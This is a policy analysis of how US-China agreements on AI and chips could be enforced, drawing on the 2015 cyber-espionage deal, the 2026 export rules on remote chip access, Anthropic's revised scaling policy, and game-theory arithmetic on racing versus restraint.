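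The revived dialogue depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office, but trouble could come sooner, because a new Congress takes office in January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told the newspaper that Democrats intend to press the administration for strict controls on advanced chips.

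### Vague terms and disputed compliance

In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of business secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not restrict other spying, so whether a theft broke the agreement depended on its purpose, which the victim usually couldn't determine. If Chinese hackers stole the design of a jet engine, China's air force might want it as much as a manufacturer would. The Chinese government could also say that the hackers had acted without its knowledge.

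Break-ins by the China-based groups that the American security company FireEye tracked began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In June 2016 FireEye reported that they had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years, and at first the agreement seemed to be working.

Several other things could explain the fall in known break-ins. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and was threatening sanctions before Xi's visit. Xi was fighting corruption in the armed forces, which may have discouraged officers from stealing secrets for private buyers, and he reorganised the military's hacking units at the end of 2015. China's civilian intelligence service also took over more of the work, and its hackers may have been better at avoiding detection, so the number of known break-ins could have fallen without a drop in hacking.

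American officials later said the thefts had resumed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month, US prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less reason to hold back and the US government had more reason to publicise violations.

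The agreement may have reduced commercial theft for a year or two, but the evidence can't separate its effect from that of the charges, the threatened sanctions and the military reforms. Clearer terms would have made violations easier to identify but might have prevented an agreement, since neither government wanted to describe its intelligence work in enough detail to say what was forbidden. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has a similar weakness, because nobody has defined a "major" operation.

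A disappointing agreement can also make the next one harder to reach. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington now believes that its cyber negotiations with Beijing under Obama put American companies at a disadvantage.

### Disputes about something else

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies could previously rent American chips in foreign data centres even when they couldn't buy them. The rule is meant to stop companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes from using such chips to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

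The rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold reported in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips already installed abroad can also need a licence if the data centre starts using them for such a customer. Exporters need licences for many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil too, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass the chips on.

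China could lose a lot of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). How much it loses will depend on how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

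China's commerce ministry said the next day that the restrictions departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

The dispute was hard to separate from the AI talks because the same officials were handling both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has also led the American side of the AI talks, so Chinese negotiators discuss safe AI development with the department that helped cut off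 China's chips.

China had not carried out its threat by late November. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to the United States until 27 January 2027. China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier chip controls. The next day, 25 November, the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January.

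Links between disputes can also protect an agreement. If a chip war would endanger trade in minerals, farm goods and aircraft, both governments have more reason to avoid one. But AI talks are an easy target for retaliation. China can cancel a meeting about AI safety without immediately hurting anyone, whereas banning mineral exports hurts its own exporters and invites new tariffs. It made a similar choice in 2022, when it suspended talks on safety at sea over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

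### Competitors who keep going

A company can break a promise of restraint even when governments are not in dispute. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

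Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace and the company that paused would be unable to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It promised to publish regular reports on risks and a plan for improving safety.

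Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when competition makes pausing unattractive, and that the new condition removes the pledge in that situation. Chris Painter of METR, the testing organisation, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

Suppose three equally advanced companies each adopt a policy of pausing only if they are clearly ahead. None is, so all three continue. They could avoid this problem if each promised to pause if the other two also paused, provided that each could check what the others were doing.

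Even after the revision, Anthropic chose to delay its next model in November 2026. But such a delay is easier under the revised policy for a company that believes it is ahead. It would be harder if a competitor overtook Anthropic just as one of Anthropic's own models proved dangerous.

### When one side could win for good

The threat of retaliation deters a government only if the government cares about later payoffs, as the calculation about slow detection showed, and only if its rival will still be able to retaliate. If the government gained a decisive lead, its rival would lose that ability.

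In the slow-detection example, each side got 3 if both showed restraint, 5 if it raced alone and 1 if both raced. If these are yearly payoffs and each year's counts for 90 per cent as much as the previous year's, permanent restraint is worth 30 today. If the rival races from the year after a violation onwards, breaking the limit is worth only 14.

Suppose the one-year head start might decide the race permanently, so that the winner keeps getting 5 every year. Breaking the limit is worthwhile if the chance of such a permanent win exceeds 44 per cent. If the winner would get 20 a year instead, a 10 per cent chance is enough. A government that suspects its rival of making this calculation also has reason to break the limit first.

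The American and Chinese governments may not value winning the AI race equally. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe there is "no single race, but multiple races", in manufacturing, robotics and other fields. If so, China has more to fear from retaliation for breaking an agreement than the United States, which expects one winner. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said Americans find this hard to believe. Some wonder whether China's stated focus on practical uses hides a secret AGI programme.

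If neither side expects a decisive victory, the threat of retaliation is stronger, but an agreement may be harder to reach in the first place. In his 1998 article *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that governments have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. The longer they expect an agreement to last, the more each can gain by holding out for better terms.

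Suppose two governments could choose between two agreements. One gives the first government a payoff of 4 a year and the second 2, and the other reverses these payoffs. Without an agreement, each gets 1. A government that gives in now gets 2 every year. If it holds out for a year, it loses 1 that year but gains an extra 2 in every later year if its rival gives in. If each year's payoff counts half as much as the previous year's, holding out is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to give in. If each year's payoff counts 90 per cent as much, a 6 per cent chance is enough.

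The conditions that make an agreement easier to enforce can also make it harder to reach. A permanent limit on computing power would affect the balance of power between the United States and China for decades, so each would have good reason to spend years bargaining over where to set it. Quick agreement isn't always a good sign, because governments have little reason to argue over terms they don't expect to keep.

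### What could make agreements last

Short renewable terms would reduce the incentive to hold out, because a government that accepted a poor bargain could soon ask for a better one. They would also let negotiators adjust limits as computing needs and national shares change. The United States and China already use such terms in trade. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) began a one-year suspension of a rule that extended export restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies. China's latest suspension of its minerals ban lasts only two months.

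But each renewal deadline gives a government a chance to leave without openly breaking the agreement. If China had let the suspension lapse in November, it could have retaliated for the chip rule without announcing a new restriction, as The Straits Times pointed out. Frequent renewals also make an agreement less likely to last. If each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of success, an agreement that needs one a year has a 95 per cent chance of surviving the year, but one that needs six has only a 74 per cent chance. Companies and laboratories also can't plan a long training run around a limit that may disappear in two months.

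Technical contacts separate from trade talks could keep working while leaders argue about tariffs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The two militaries offer some evidence that talks can continue during a trade dispute. Their working group on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and was in session when the chip rule took effect (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

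Such contacts could also reduce dependence on the two presidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without presidential intervention (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Separating safety talks from trade disputes is harder for AI than for ships, though. Naval officers can discuss a safe distance between two destroyers without mentioning tariffs, but experts who discuss limits on training soon have to discuss chips. Officials also can't settle disagreements within their own governments. The Korea Times reports that the two militaries have been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that different views inside the US administration have slowed it.

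Prepared texts would help governments act quickly when a crisis makes agreement possible. Leicht wants researchers to draft workable proposals in advance, in the language of the officials who would use them. He suggests dividing the proposals into parts, so that leaders at a late-night meeting could accept one measure without the rest. He cites as a warning the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined expert advice because leaders wanted to punish Germany. He thinks the resulting terms helped to destroy German democracy.

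But a text written in advance may address the wrong danger, and Leicht accepts that simple proposals will leave out cases some people fear most. Good drafting also can't make later governments want to keep an agreement. The Iran deal and its annexes ran to more than 150 pages, and Trump still abandoned it.

Graduated responses, which start small and grow if violations continue, would keep one ambiguous incident from ending an agreement. Suppose there are 20 innocent incidents a year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a breach. The chance of at least one false accusation in a year is 64 per cent. If governments abandoned the agreement at the first apparent breach, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting two years. Asking for an explanation first, then briefly suspending some benefit if necessary, would give them time to find the mistake.

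China's actions in November resembled a graduated response. It threatened countermeasures, waited to see how Washington would enforce the rule, and extended the minerals suspension for a short period. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" but had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, and kept a "re-escalation switch" to use if the next American restriction went further.

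Small penalties also encourage small violations. A developer that exceeded a limit on computing power by 5 per cent in the first year, and then grew its training runs by another 5 per cent each year, would be 63 per cent over the limit by the tenth year, though no single step would justify a strong response. If one violation could produce a decisive lead, a government that starts with a mild response may not get the chance to strengthen it.
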